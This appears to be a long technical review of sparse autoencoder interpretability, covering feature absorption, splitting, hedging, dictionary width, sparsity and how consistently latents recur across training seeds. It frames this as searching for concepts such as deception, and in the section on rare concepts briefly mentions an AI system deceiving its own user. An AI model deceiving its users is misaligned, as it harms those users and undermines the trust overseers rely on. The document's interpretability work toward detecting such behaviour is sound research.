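Chanin and colleagues' method can't measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. At about layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where it will give its answer. After that, ablating a latent at the word's position hardly affects the answer, so the measured rate would be close to zero however much absorption there was. They believe absorption continues in the later layers, but ablation can't confirm it.

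### Including partial absorption

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adapted this test for a suite of benchmarks, which they ran on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Inspecting examples by hand, they found that in some SAEs most absorption was partial, shared between several latents, or both. The original rate would miss nearly all of this absorption.

They therefore replaced ablation with a comparison of directions. For each word that the probe classifies correctly, they calculate how much of the probe's direction comes from the main latents and how much from other latents. If the main latents supply less of it than the activation contains, the word's score is

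$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p},$$

where $a_i$ is a latent's activation, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $p$ the probe's direction. Otherwise, the score is zero. The SAE's score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose an activation contains 10 units of the S direction. The main latent supplies 3, and two other latents supply 4 and 2. The score for this word is $6/9$, or about 0.67. Under Chanin and colleagues' definition, the word doesn't count as absorbed because the main latent fired.

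This version works at every layer and doesn't need a prompt that makes the model spell, but it doesn't show that the model uses the absorbing latents. It may also overstate absorption. The definition allows for a minimum similarity between an absorbing latent and the probe, and for a minimum contribution, but Karvonen and colleagues set both so low that any active latent pointing even slightly along the probe's direction counts. In a model with superposition, unrelated latents will often point that way by chance, so the score probably includes some ordinary interference.

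The measured rate of absorption depends heavily on how it is defined. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied the benchmark to an existing ReLU SAE for Mistral 7B. On average, latents other than the main ones supplied 66.1% of the SAE's representation of the first letter. But full absorption, in which all the main latents are below an activation threshold and another latent supplies a substantial part of the letter's representation, occurred on only 17.0% of the words. The second number matters more to someone who wants to use a latent as a detector, because a latent that fires weakly can still reveal the concept if the detection threshold is low enough.

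Dalili and Mahdavi also trained SAEs of three recent designs on GPT-2 small, each with 24,576 latents and an L0 of about 120. The BatchTopK SAE had the lowest rate of full absorption of the three, at 21.4%, so by this measure its main latents failed to fire on about one word in five.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their own SAEs, all on the same data, and found the same trends as Chanin and colleagues. Absorption fell as L0 rose, and it increased as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The increase was slight only in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once.

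Published absorption scores can run in either direction. Karvonen and colleagues subtract the score from 1 in their charts, so that higher is better. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, also treat higher scores as better. They set half the weights in the main components of Gemma 2 2B to zero and trained new SAEs on the reduced model. The new SAEs scored about the same on absorption as the SAEs made for the original model.

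The benchmark's percentages have two limitations. It takes its words from the model's vocabulary and counts each once, whether common or rare. Common words are the most likely to have their own latents, so the share of absorbed cases in ordinary text could well be higher. The benchmark also relies on the model representing spelling well. Results for the much smaller Pythia-160M followed substantially different patterns from those for Gemma 2 2B, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents spelling and their other test concepts too weakly.

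### From letters to meanings

Letters such as S are a useful test case because absorption should affect any general feature with specific cases, including those that matter more for what a model might do. The argument for this doesn't depend on spelling. But spelling is an unusual hierarchy, and it isn't obvious whether absorption would affect a concept such as deception more or less.

Some differences suggest that deception would be absorbed less than first letters are. A word always has the same first letter, but a forged passport may signal deception in one text and be a museum exhibit in another. The toy experiments showed that such exceptions weaken absorption. The children of a letter are also whole words, many of which occur often enough for SAEs to learn latents for them. Particular kinds of deception are much rarer, so a dictionary may have few latents that could absorb the general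 deception feature.

Absorption is harder to identify for deception than for letters, where a researcher can check every miss against the correct answer. Labels for deception are open to dispute, so when the general latent doesn't activate on an example, the label may be wrong, the probe may be relying on something else common in the labelled examples, or the latent may have been absorbed. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests of this kind cover only concepts with reliable labels, a small part of what a language model represents.

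Dalili and Mahdavi provide the most direct evidence beyond spelling. Using names as they occur in ordinary text, they extended the benchmark to ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colors, directions, seasons, languages and animals. In each family, the parent is the category, such as "weekday", and the children are its members.

Absorption was more severe for the families than for first letters. The lowest average score among the same three designs for GPT-2 small was 46.4%, meaning that latents other than the main ones supplied nearly half of the category's representation. The BatchTopK SAE scored 55.2% on the families and 25.3% on first letters. These estimates are rough. Dalili and Mahdavi trained each design with three seeds, and the standard deviation across them was 18 percentage points for TopK.

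Part of this may not be absorption in the original sense. In Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week and for the months form rings, so Monday and Thursday differ in their position on a circle. A single latent has a single direction and can't represent a ring. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that when an SAE is limited to fewer active latents than such a feature has dimensions, it needs more decoder directions as the required accuracy rises. Several latents would then share the days of the week even if no general latent had lost cases to a more specific one. Someone searching for the category would have much the same problem, since no single latent covers it. But the high scores for families don't show that the mechanism behind the S latent is twice as strong for meanings as for spelling.

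Zhang and colleagues tested many more categories in Pythia-160m. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific, and used 75 new families at layer 6 and 41 at layer 11 in their final test. When they replaced the true members of each family with members of other families, the correlations disappeared. This is good evidence that SAE dictionaries reflect real hierarchies of meaning. However, their score compares decoder directions and doesn't measure whether the general latent fires, so it can't be converted into the share of cases that latent misses.

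The members of all these categories can be listed. Instances of deception can't be listed in the same way, and the available results don't include an absorption rate for deception. The results do make it hard to argue that absorption is specific to spelling.

### Looking for absorption without labels

Both versions of the first-letter test require a probe trained on labelled examples. This limits their usefulness, because someone who already has a reliable probe for a concept such as deception has less need of a latent for it. A method that detected absorption using only the SAE would be far more useful, and researchers have tried several ways to develop one.

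*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses a simpler method than training a probe and running ablations. It compares the sets of tokens on which latents fire, treating each letter as a parent and two-letter beginnings as its children, so "st" is a child of "s". In one case, absorption affected 35% of a letter's tokens. The method still needs labels showing which tokens begin with the letter.

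Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, do without labels. Given a pair of latents that form a parent and child, such as "tennis" and "tennis racket", they calculate how often the parent fires when the child does:

$$P(\text{parent fires} \mid \text{child fires}).$$

A value of 1 rules out full absorption for that pair. To detect partial absorption, they take all inputs on which at least one child fires and calculate the rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its most active child. If the parent's activation tends to fall as the child's rises, the child is probably taking over the parent's direction. They applied these measures to SAEs trained on images, not text, and found that both kinds of absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies.

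The difficulty is deciding which latents are parent and child. Some SAE designs build the hierarchy in, but for an ordinary SAE someone has to construct it afterwards. One natural way is to link latents that often fire together, but the latents in a fully absorbed pair never fire together. The latents for S and "short" in Gemma 2 2B would look unrelated, so nobody would calculate a score for them. With this kind of hierarchy, the measures can find partial absorption but will tend to miss the most complete cases.

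Another possible sign of absorption is a mismatch between the encoder and decoder, which absorption produced in the toy experiments. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for this mismatch in real SAEs but caution that it may have other causes.

One could also look for latents that have similar effects on the rest of the model but never fire on the same token. The latents for S and "short" fit this description, since both give the model the information that a word begins with S. But so do the latents for lowercase and uppercase L, which are an ordinary case of splitting, and so might latents for Monday and Tuesday. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to work out what each latent represents and test whether one of them should have fired where the other did. That again requires examples of the general concept, including some on which its supposed latent doesn't fire.

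## What happens to a concept as the dictionary gets larger?

A wider SAE has latents for some concepts that a narrower one lacks, but it can also represent other concepts differently. Some general latents split into several specific ones, and features that had separate latents, such as a colour and a shape, can combine into one. Narrow SAEs often mix features that tend to occur together, and wider ones are less prone to this. A search for a concept may therefore succeed at one width and fail at another, and the larger dictionary isn't always the better one to search.

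### One latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023. One of their examples was base64, which encodes any kind of data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A small SAE had one latent for base64 text. A larger one had three instead, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII (data that was ordinary text before encoding). No single latent in the larger dictionary covered all base64 text.

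A concept can also split within a single SAE. The lowercase and uppercase latents for L, numbers 7112 and 7657, come from the same SAE, which has about 16,000 latents and was trained on layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and colleagues detected this split as in their absorption test, using k-sparse probes, which use only k latents, for each k from 1 to 15. To choose the latents, they first trained a probe on all of them, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights toward zero. They then kept the k latents with the largest weights and trained an ordinary probe on those alone.

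Suppose 70 of 100 words beginning with L are lowercase. The first latent fires on all 70, the second fires on 15 of the 30 uppercase words, and neither fires on anything else. The first latent alone has a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.82. Using both raises recall to 0.85 and F1 to 0.92. F1 rose by a similar amount, 0.05 to 0.1, in the splits that Chanin and colleagues inspected. For the letter N, which had not split, F1 stayed roughly constant as k, the number of latents used, increased.

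If the probe now gains a third latent that fires on just one of the missing words, F1 rises by less than 0.01, well below the 0.03 that Chanin and colleagues require for a split. The test therefore distinguishes a split from absorption only by how many cases each extra latent covers. If a concept is scattered over dozens of narrow latents, F1 rises so slowly that the curve looks almost flat, as it does for a concept with one good latent. But F1 stays low for the scattered concept, so a searcher needs to check its level as well as its jumps.

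Splits were more frequent in SAEs with a lower L0, so how finely an SAE divides a concept depends on L0 as well as width.

### How much of a larger dictionary is new?

If splitting were the only effect of width, a larger dictionary would contain the same information in smaller pieces. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents from one SAE into another, which they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents. They also used two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

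A latent from a larger SAE is called novel if inserting it into a smaller SAE lowers that SAE's squared error. Inserting a reconstruction latent raises the error, because the smaller SAE already represents that information and the stitched SAE adds it twice.

Testing every combination of latents would have taken far too long, so they used a shortcut based on decoder directions. A latent $i$ in the larger SAE counts as novel if its direction is not very similar to any direction in the smaller one:

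$$\max_j \cos\left(d_i^{\text{large}},\, d_j^{\text{small}}\right) < \theta$$

They set the threshold $\theta$ to 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, after inserting latents one at a time and comparing each latent's similarity with the change in error. The rule predicts that change well but not perfectly, and the thresholds differ so much that neither would be a safe choice for a third model.

By this rule, 657 (about 43%) of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE has no such latent, and its closest ones have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On tokens where this latent fires, the smaller SAE's squared error is 0.59 higher than on other tokens, compared with only 0.29 higher for the larger SAE. Adding the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its overall error by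 almost 10%.

Chance variation between training runs can explain only a small part of the 43% mismatch between the two dictionaries. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents had a counterpart above the threshold.

A reconstruction latent has to replace its counterparts, because otherwise the stitched SAE represents the same thing twice. Leask and colleagues linked all pairs of latents above the threshold and swapped each linked group as a whole. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, so the larger SAE was using some of its extra width to represent information the smaller one already captured, but more sparsely. They could turn the SAE with 768 latents into the one with 12,288 step by step, by adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups.

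Across the eight dictionaries, the squared error fell with every doubling of width, from 2.72 at the smallest to 1.14 at the largest, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44.

### Rare concepts need wide dictionaries

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues looked for latents for concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet had certainly learned, including places and chemical elements. The model could list all the boroughs of London and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents.

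The more often a concept occurred in the training data, the more likely it was to have its own latent. Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts, such as chemical elements that a smaller dictionary had left out. The reconstruction may still approximate a London borough that has no latent of its own, for example by combining latents for London and for local government. But a search for that borough would find only the more general latents.

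The stated width of a dictionary exaggerates how many concepts it can hold. Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of the latents were dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary was therefore 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working latents.

Even the live latents in the largest dictionary are mostly specialised, and the average one fires on less than one token in 39,000. Some of the latents counted as dead may also be live, because a latent for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would have about a 90% chance of not firing in the 10-million-token sample.

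Deception in general is a common subject in books and news, so it is unlikely to be too rare for a large dictionary to include. An AI system deceiving its own user is probably much rarer in the training text. The more specific the concept, the larger the dictionary may have to be to include it.

### Two features in one latent

A larger dictionary can also make a concept harder to find. Some of the reconstruction latents that Leask and colleagues examined in the larger SAE each resembled several latents in the smaller one. They combined the meanings of those latents rather than dividing one latent into parts.

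They explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE can encode a blue square in two ways:

| Dictionary | Number of latents | Latents active for a blue square |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for each colour and each shape | 3 + 3 = 6 | 2: "blue" and "square" |
| One latent for each combination | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1: "blue square" |

Both dictionaries can rebuild every coloured shape, but the second is sparser. It needs only three more latents here, but the difference grows quickly. 20 colours and 20 shapes would need 40 separate latents or 400 combined ones. A narrow SAE doesn't have enough latents for many combinations, so combined latents become more of a problem as width increases.

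The dictionary with nine latents has no latent for "blue". If the three shapes are equally common, the latents for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles each have perfect precision but a recall of one third, for an F1 of 0.50. A k-sparse probe with three latents would recover the concept completely. But without labelled examples, someone who found the "blue square" latent would see a sensible concept and have no reason to think that "blue" was missing.

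Colours and shapes, like the independent features in *Broken Latents*, can combine without any hierarchy between them, as long as they sometimes occur together and the SAE has spare latents.

To find out whether such combinations occur in real dictionaries, Leask and colleagues trained SAEs on the decoder directions of another SAE. These meta-SAEs break each decoder direction into simpler ones, called meta-latents. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 decoder directions in a GPT-2 SAE.

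The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sports, references to Ireland, and words starting with R. Absorption would produce first-letter components like these.

Leask and colleagues checked the breakdowns by showing GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction was only slightly worse. Many latents in a wide dictionary therefore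 look like combinations of latents from a narrow one.

But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest might include something specific to Einstein that isn't a sum of general properties. A model may also represent Einstein as a single feature whose direction overlaps with those for science and Germany. The breakdown is good evidence that the latent contains more general directions, but it doesn't show whether the SAE or the model combined them.

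### What narrow dictionaries get wrong

These results suggest that a search for a general concept is more likely to find it intact in a narrow dictionary, but a narrow SAE also tends to mix features. In *Broken Latents*, for example, the single-latent SAE mixed a parent feature with its children. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that this happens even between features that are merely correlated.

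They trained an SAE with a single latent on two features whose directions, $u$ and $v$, are at right angles. The feature $u$ was present on 25% of inputs. They varied how often $v$ occurred with and without it:

| Relation | Chance of $v$ when $u$ is present | Chance of $v$ when $u$ is absent | Direction of the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.20 | 0.20 | $u$ |
| $v$ occurs only with $u$ | 0.20 | 0 | $u$ plus some of $v$ |
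| Positively correlated | 0.20 | 0.10 | $u$ plus some of $v$, if the sparsity penalty is low |
| Negatively correlated | 0.10 | 0.20 | $u$ minus some of $v$ |

A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Assume that the latent fires at strength 1 whenever $u$ is present and is silent otherwise. On inputs without $u$, the SAE has only its decoder bias, and the best bias is the average amount of $v$ on those inputs. On inputs with $u$, the latent has to supply $u$ and correct the bias. The decoder direction with the lowest squared error is therefore

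$$u + \big[P(v \mid u) - P(v \mid \text{not } u)\big]\,v.$$

The bracketed term is zero when the features are independent. Otherwise it has the same sign as their correlation, so the latent that reconstructs best does not represent $u$ alone.

A stronger sparsity penalty helps only when the correlation is positive. In that case, a latent that includes some of $v$ may also fire when $v$ occurs alone, which adds to the penalty. In the hierarchy, $v$ never occurs alone, so the extra component adds nothing to the penalty. When the correlation is negative, the component of $v$ in the encoder is negative and doesn't make the latent fire more often.

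Hedging, as the paper calls this mixing, changes both the general latent's encoder and its decoder direction, whereas absorption changes only the encoder. *Feature Hedging* uses this difference to measure hedging in real SAEs. It adds 64 latents to a trained SAE and continues training it, while also training the original for the same time. If the old latents contained parts of features that now have their own latents, the old latents' decoder directions should lose those parts. The hedging degree is the average change along the new latents' directions, minus the change along random directions.

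In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was highest at widths of 4,096 latents and below. It fell considerably as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. In one case, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to represent CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such style sheets. The old latent had evidently contained part of the more specific style-sheet concept.

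Hedging decreases with width, while absorption increases. A narrower dictionary therefore reduces the gaps in a general latent, but it also makes the latent's direction less accurate, and the latent may also respond to other concepts that often occur with its own.

### Too few active latents

An SAE with plenty of latents can still mix features if it is limited to using too few of them at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that an average input contained two. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, but training moved the SAE away from it. The latents for the other four features each took on a positive component of the first feature. When the correlations were negative,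 the component was negative too.

A larger experiment had 50 features, with 11 present on average. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73. An SAE made of the 50 true directions and restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and here they would have chosen the trained SAE over the one with the true directions.

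An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, though many latents remained correct. An L0 of 5 affected every latent. SAEs that started with too high an L0 and moved gradually to 11 still learned the right features, but those that started too low kept many wrong ones.

Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model on an average token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require knowing the features. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their decoder directions will be more similar. The average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of these directions was lowest at the correct L0 in the toy model. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 k-sparse probing tasks when L0 was about 200. Many publicly available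 SAEs have an L0 below 100.

They warn that this measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is much too low than at finding the best one. Its curve for one layer of Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values. In another layer, at an L0 of 750, some latents appeared to fire too often and others too rarely, so there may be no L0 that suits every latent.

The first-letter experiments suggested a lower L0, between 25 and 100, but they used different SAEs and a different test. When a single latent is used to detect a concept, all its false positives count as errors, whereas a k-sparse probe can use other latents to correct them. Some of the probes in *Sparse but Wrong* used 16 latents. The best L0 therefore depends partly on whether one latent is needed or several can be combined. A very low L0 is a poor choice in either case, because it makes both absorption and mixing more likely.

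### Is there a right width?

Leask and colleagues tested how well the best single latent in each of their GPT-2 SAEs could classify texts by properties such as sentiment and language. No width was best on all eight datasets, and accuracy didn't rise or fall steadily with width. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

Experiments on images gave a similar result with better control over the concepts. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of image models. They used photographs of birds that people had labelled with attributes such as breast pattern, and matched each attribute to a group of up to three latents. The group consistently matched the attribute better than the best single latent did.

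A larger dictionary contains more latents that could match a label by chance, and even untrained SAEs scored higher as they got wider. After Klotz and colleagues subtracted this effect, the best width on the bird photographs was 256 for Matryoshka SAEs, 512 for BatchTopK and 2,048 for TopK. On photographs of everyday scenes, the scores of most designs kept rising or levelled off at larger widths.

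They also edited the bird photographs to change one attribute, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matching latents responded. In TopK SAEs, the score on this test peaked at a small width and then fell sharply, even though the latents' match with the labels was still improving. Some latents in the wider dictionaries were evidently responding to something that often accompanies the attribute rather than to the attribute itself. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate widths, but their figures are for small dictionaries of image features and can't be applied to language models.

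The best dictionary width for a search depends on the concept. A narrow or moderate dictionary is a better starting point for a broad concept, because a wide one is more likely to have split it or combined it with other things. A rare or very specific concept may have a latent only in a wide dictionary. A searcher doesn't know in advance how broadly the model represents a concept such as deception, so it makes sense to search several widths and test groups of latents in each.

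## How many features do two training runs share?

Someone who finds no latent for a concept can train the same SAE again with a different seed. Whether this is likely to help depends on how much the new dictionary differs from the old one.

### Matching the latents

The latents in an SAE have no natural order. If latents 5 and 900 swap places, along with their encoder and decoder weights, the SAE works exactly as before. Two runs could therefore learn the same latents in different positions, so we have to work out which latents correspond before we can compare them.

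Researchers usually start with the cosine similarity between every latent in one run and every latent in the other. Suppose runs A and B have three latents each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in run A with the most similar latent in run B. A1 and A2 both match B1, and A3 matches B3. All three similarities are above 0.7, a common threshold for calling two latents the same, so run B seems to contain everything in run A. But run A doesn't seem to contain B2, whose best match there has a similarity of only 0.30.

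One-to-one matching uses each latent only once. With three latents in each run, there are six pairings. The best one matches A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. Its average similarity is 0.72, and two of its three pairs pass the threshold. With tens of thousands of latents, there are too many pairings to try, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently.

Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching differ when several latents in one run resemble a single latent in the other. For example, A1 might fire on words beginning with a lowercase L and A2 on words beginning with an uppercase L, while B1 fires on both. Nearest-neighbour matching is better for finding out whether run B has anything similar to A2. One-to-one matching is better for comparing whole dictionaries, since it doesn't count B1 twice. Paulo and Belrose found that the choice made little difference in practice, because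 most latents' one-to-one matches were also their nearest neighbours.

### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between the SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings paired it with the same latent in the other SAE and both similarities were at least 0.7.

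Only 42% of the latents were shared. Most similarities were either high or low, so it makes sense to divide the latents into shared ones and "orphans". The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from the same test on SAEs with about 131,000 latents.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results much better than one that falls to zero. Each new run is therefore likely to contain some latents that no previous run had.

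Wider SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents between runs, as did SAEs with a higher k, while longer training increased the overlap. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. The effect of k suggests that absorption isn't the main cause of the differences between runs, because absorption is worse at a low L0, where runs shared more latents.

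Orphans matter to a searcher because they aren't all noise. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then scored how well the explanation distinguished 100 texts on which the latent fired from 100 on which it didn't. Explanations of shared latents scored higher on average, but many orphans also had good explanations. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. Its match in the other run had a similarity of about 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

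This example shows that a run can lack a latent that a person would recognise as meaningful. It doesn't show how common such cases are, because Paulo and Belrose chose it for having an explanation that scored well in one run and badly in the other.

### Why the numbers differ so much

Earlier studies had found much more overlap. Leask and colleagues reported 94% overlap for GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, 2024) also found that ordinary SAEs for GPT-2 small learned similar latents from different seeds.

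Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to the earlier SAEs using ReLU and having fewer latents. Their own tests on GPT-2 support the first reason. The second is less convincing for the result of Braun and colleagues, whose dictionaries started with 46,080 latents, more than the Pythia SAEs had. However, only about 26,000 latents stayed active in the SAE they examined most closely. Both earlier studies also used a more lenient test, which looked for the nearest decoder direction and didn't require the encoders to match.

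The training objective also affects how many features two runs share. Braun and colleagues trained some SAEs to preserve the language model's final output instead of reconstructing the activation. These SAEs learned quite different latents from different seeds, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce the same output in different ways. When the objective also required the SAE to preserve the activations at later layers, the latents were again similar across seeds.

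In more recent results for TopK SAEs, the share of latents that recur across runs ranges from almost none to well over half. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds. They called a latent stable if each of the other two runs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. After training on a billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3.4% at k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 never fired, and only about 16% of those that did were stable.

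In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same layer of the same model. Their standard TopK SAEs shared fewer than 2% of their live latents across three seeds under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. Fewer than 10% of the latents had a match even when Jedryszek and Crook compared only the decoders, so the strictness of the rule explains only part of the gap from the 64% that Lim and colleagues found. The rest must come from the width or other details of training.

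The rule for counting a latent as shared can also change the percentage a lot by itself. In a smaller experiment, Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of latents had a close nearest neighbour in another run, but only 1.7% counted as shared under the strict rule. A percentage of shared latents therefore means little unless we know the rule and the training settings.

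Even the lower figures may overstate how many features SAEs share when different groups train them independently. Paulo and Belrose presented the data to every run in the same order, as did Lim and colleagues. Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes the runs easier to match, and they didn't test the effect of changing the order.

Gemma Scope, the collection used in many of the experiments on absorption, has a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose report that, according to the DeepMind interpretability team, every SAE in it started from the same seed. Another group had matched latents between neighbouring layers in this collection, and Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depended on the shared seed. For the same reason, finding similar latents in several Gemma Scope SAEs is weaker evidence than finding them in runs with different seeds.

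Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which latents would be stable. They fitted a classifier to six properties of each latent, such as how often it fired. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the classifier ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The most informative property was the average similarity between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to reappear, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected.

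Training the classifier requires results from several seeds, but once trained, it works fairly well on other models. It can help someone decide whether to trust a latent they have found, but it only assesses latents that exist, so it can't identify the concepts a run has missed.

### What makes two latents the same?

These comparisons rely mainly on the directions of the latents. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish three kinds of similarity:

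- Decoder similarity is the cosine between the two decoder directions.
- Activation similarity is high when the latents fire on the same tokens with the same relative strength.
- Causal similarity is high when removing either latent changes the model's output in the same way.

For latents $j$ and $k$ with activations $f_j$ and $f_k$, the activation similarity is

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}},$$

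where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. It is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their activations are always proportional.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. Two latents might have the same decoder direction, with one firing when a feature is weak and the other when it is strong. Their decoder similarity is then 1 and their activation similarity is 0. Two latents can also fire identically but have decoder directions at right angles, if they represent different features that always occur together at the same strength.

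Latents with nearly the same direction can have opposite effects. Suppose their directions are proportional to $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Their cosine similarity is 0.98. But if the rest of the model is unaffected by $u$ and responds linearly to $v$, the two latents change the output in opposite directions.

For a more practical example, suppose run A has an intact "starts with S" latent, while in run B a "short" latent has absorbed a fifth of the cases. Absorption leaves the general latent's decoder direction unchanged, so the two general latents have a decoder similarity of 1. If the feature always has the same strength, their activation similarity is $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.89. The latents match well by both measures, even though the one in run B misses 20% of the words that start with S.

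To describe such partial matches, Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move quantities from one set of places to another. Each latent has a weight, which is its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. The method moves the weight from one dictionary to the other, and moving it between latents with similar activations costs less. If $P_{jk}$ is the weight moved from latent $j$ to latent $k$, it minimises

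$$\sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\, 2(1-\rho_{jk}),$$

subject to every latent sending or receiving exactly its own weight. In practice, they add a term that spreads the weight out a little. Unlike one-to-one matching, this allows one latent to have several counterparts.

In the absorption example, 80% of the weight of run A's S latent goes to the S latent in run B, and the other 20% goes to the "short" latent. The method can also describe splitting. Suppose run A has one latent for L, and run B has separate latents for lowercase and uppercase L, which account for 70% and 30% of the cases. The weight divides in the same proportions. The activation similarities are 0.84 and 0.55, so a threshold of 0.7 would find only the lowercase latent.

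These results are for a few latents in isolation, but in a whole dictionary, other latents compete for the same weight. Suvorikova and colleagues give a real example from SAEs with 64 latents for TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories. A latent in one run and a latent in another both responded strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On texts about families, 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. A match can therefore be almost complete for one latent and only partial for the other. They caution that these figures depend on the text and don't show that two latents have the same meaning or effect on the model.

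*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) directly tested whether matched latents have similar effects on a model's output, using SAEs for two image models. Li removed a latent, separately removed its one-to-one match from another run, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

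Li also gives a formula for the same error at the layer where the latents act:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

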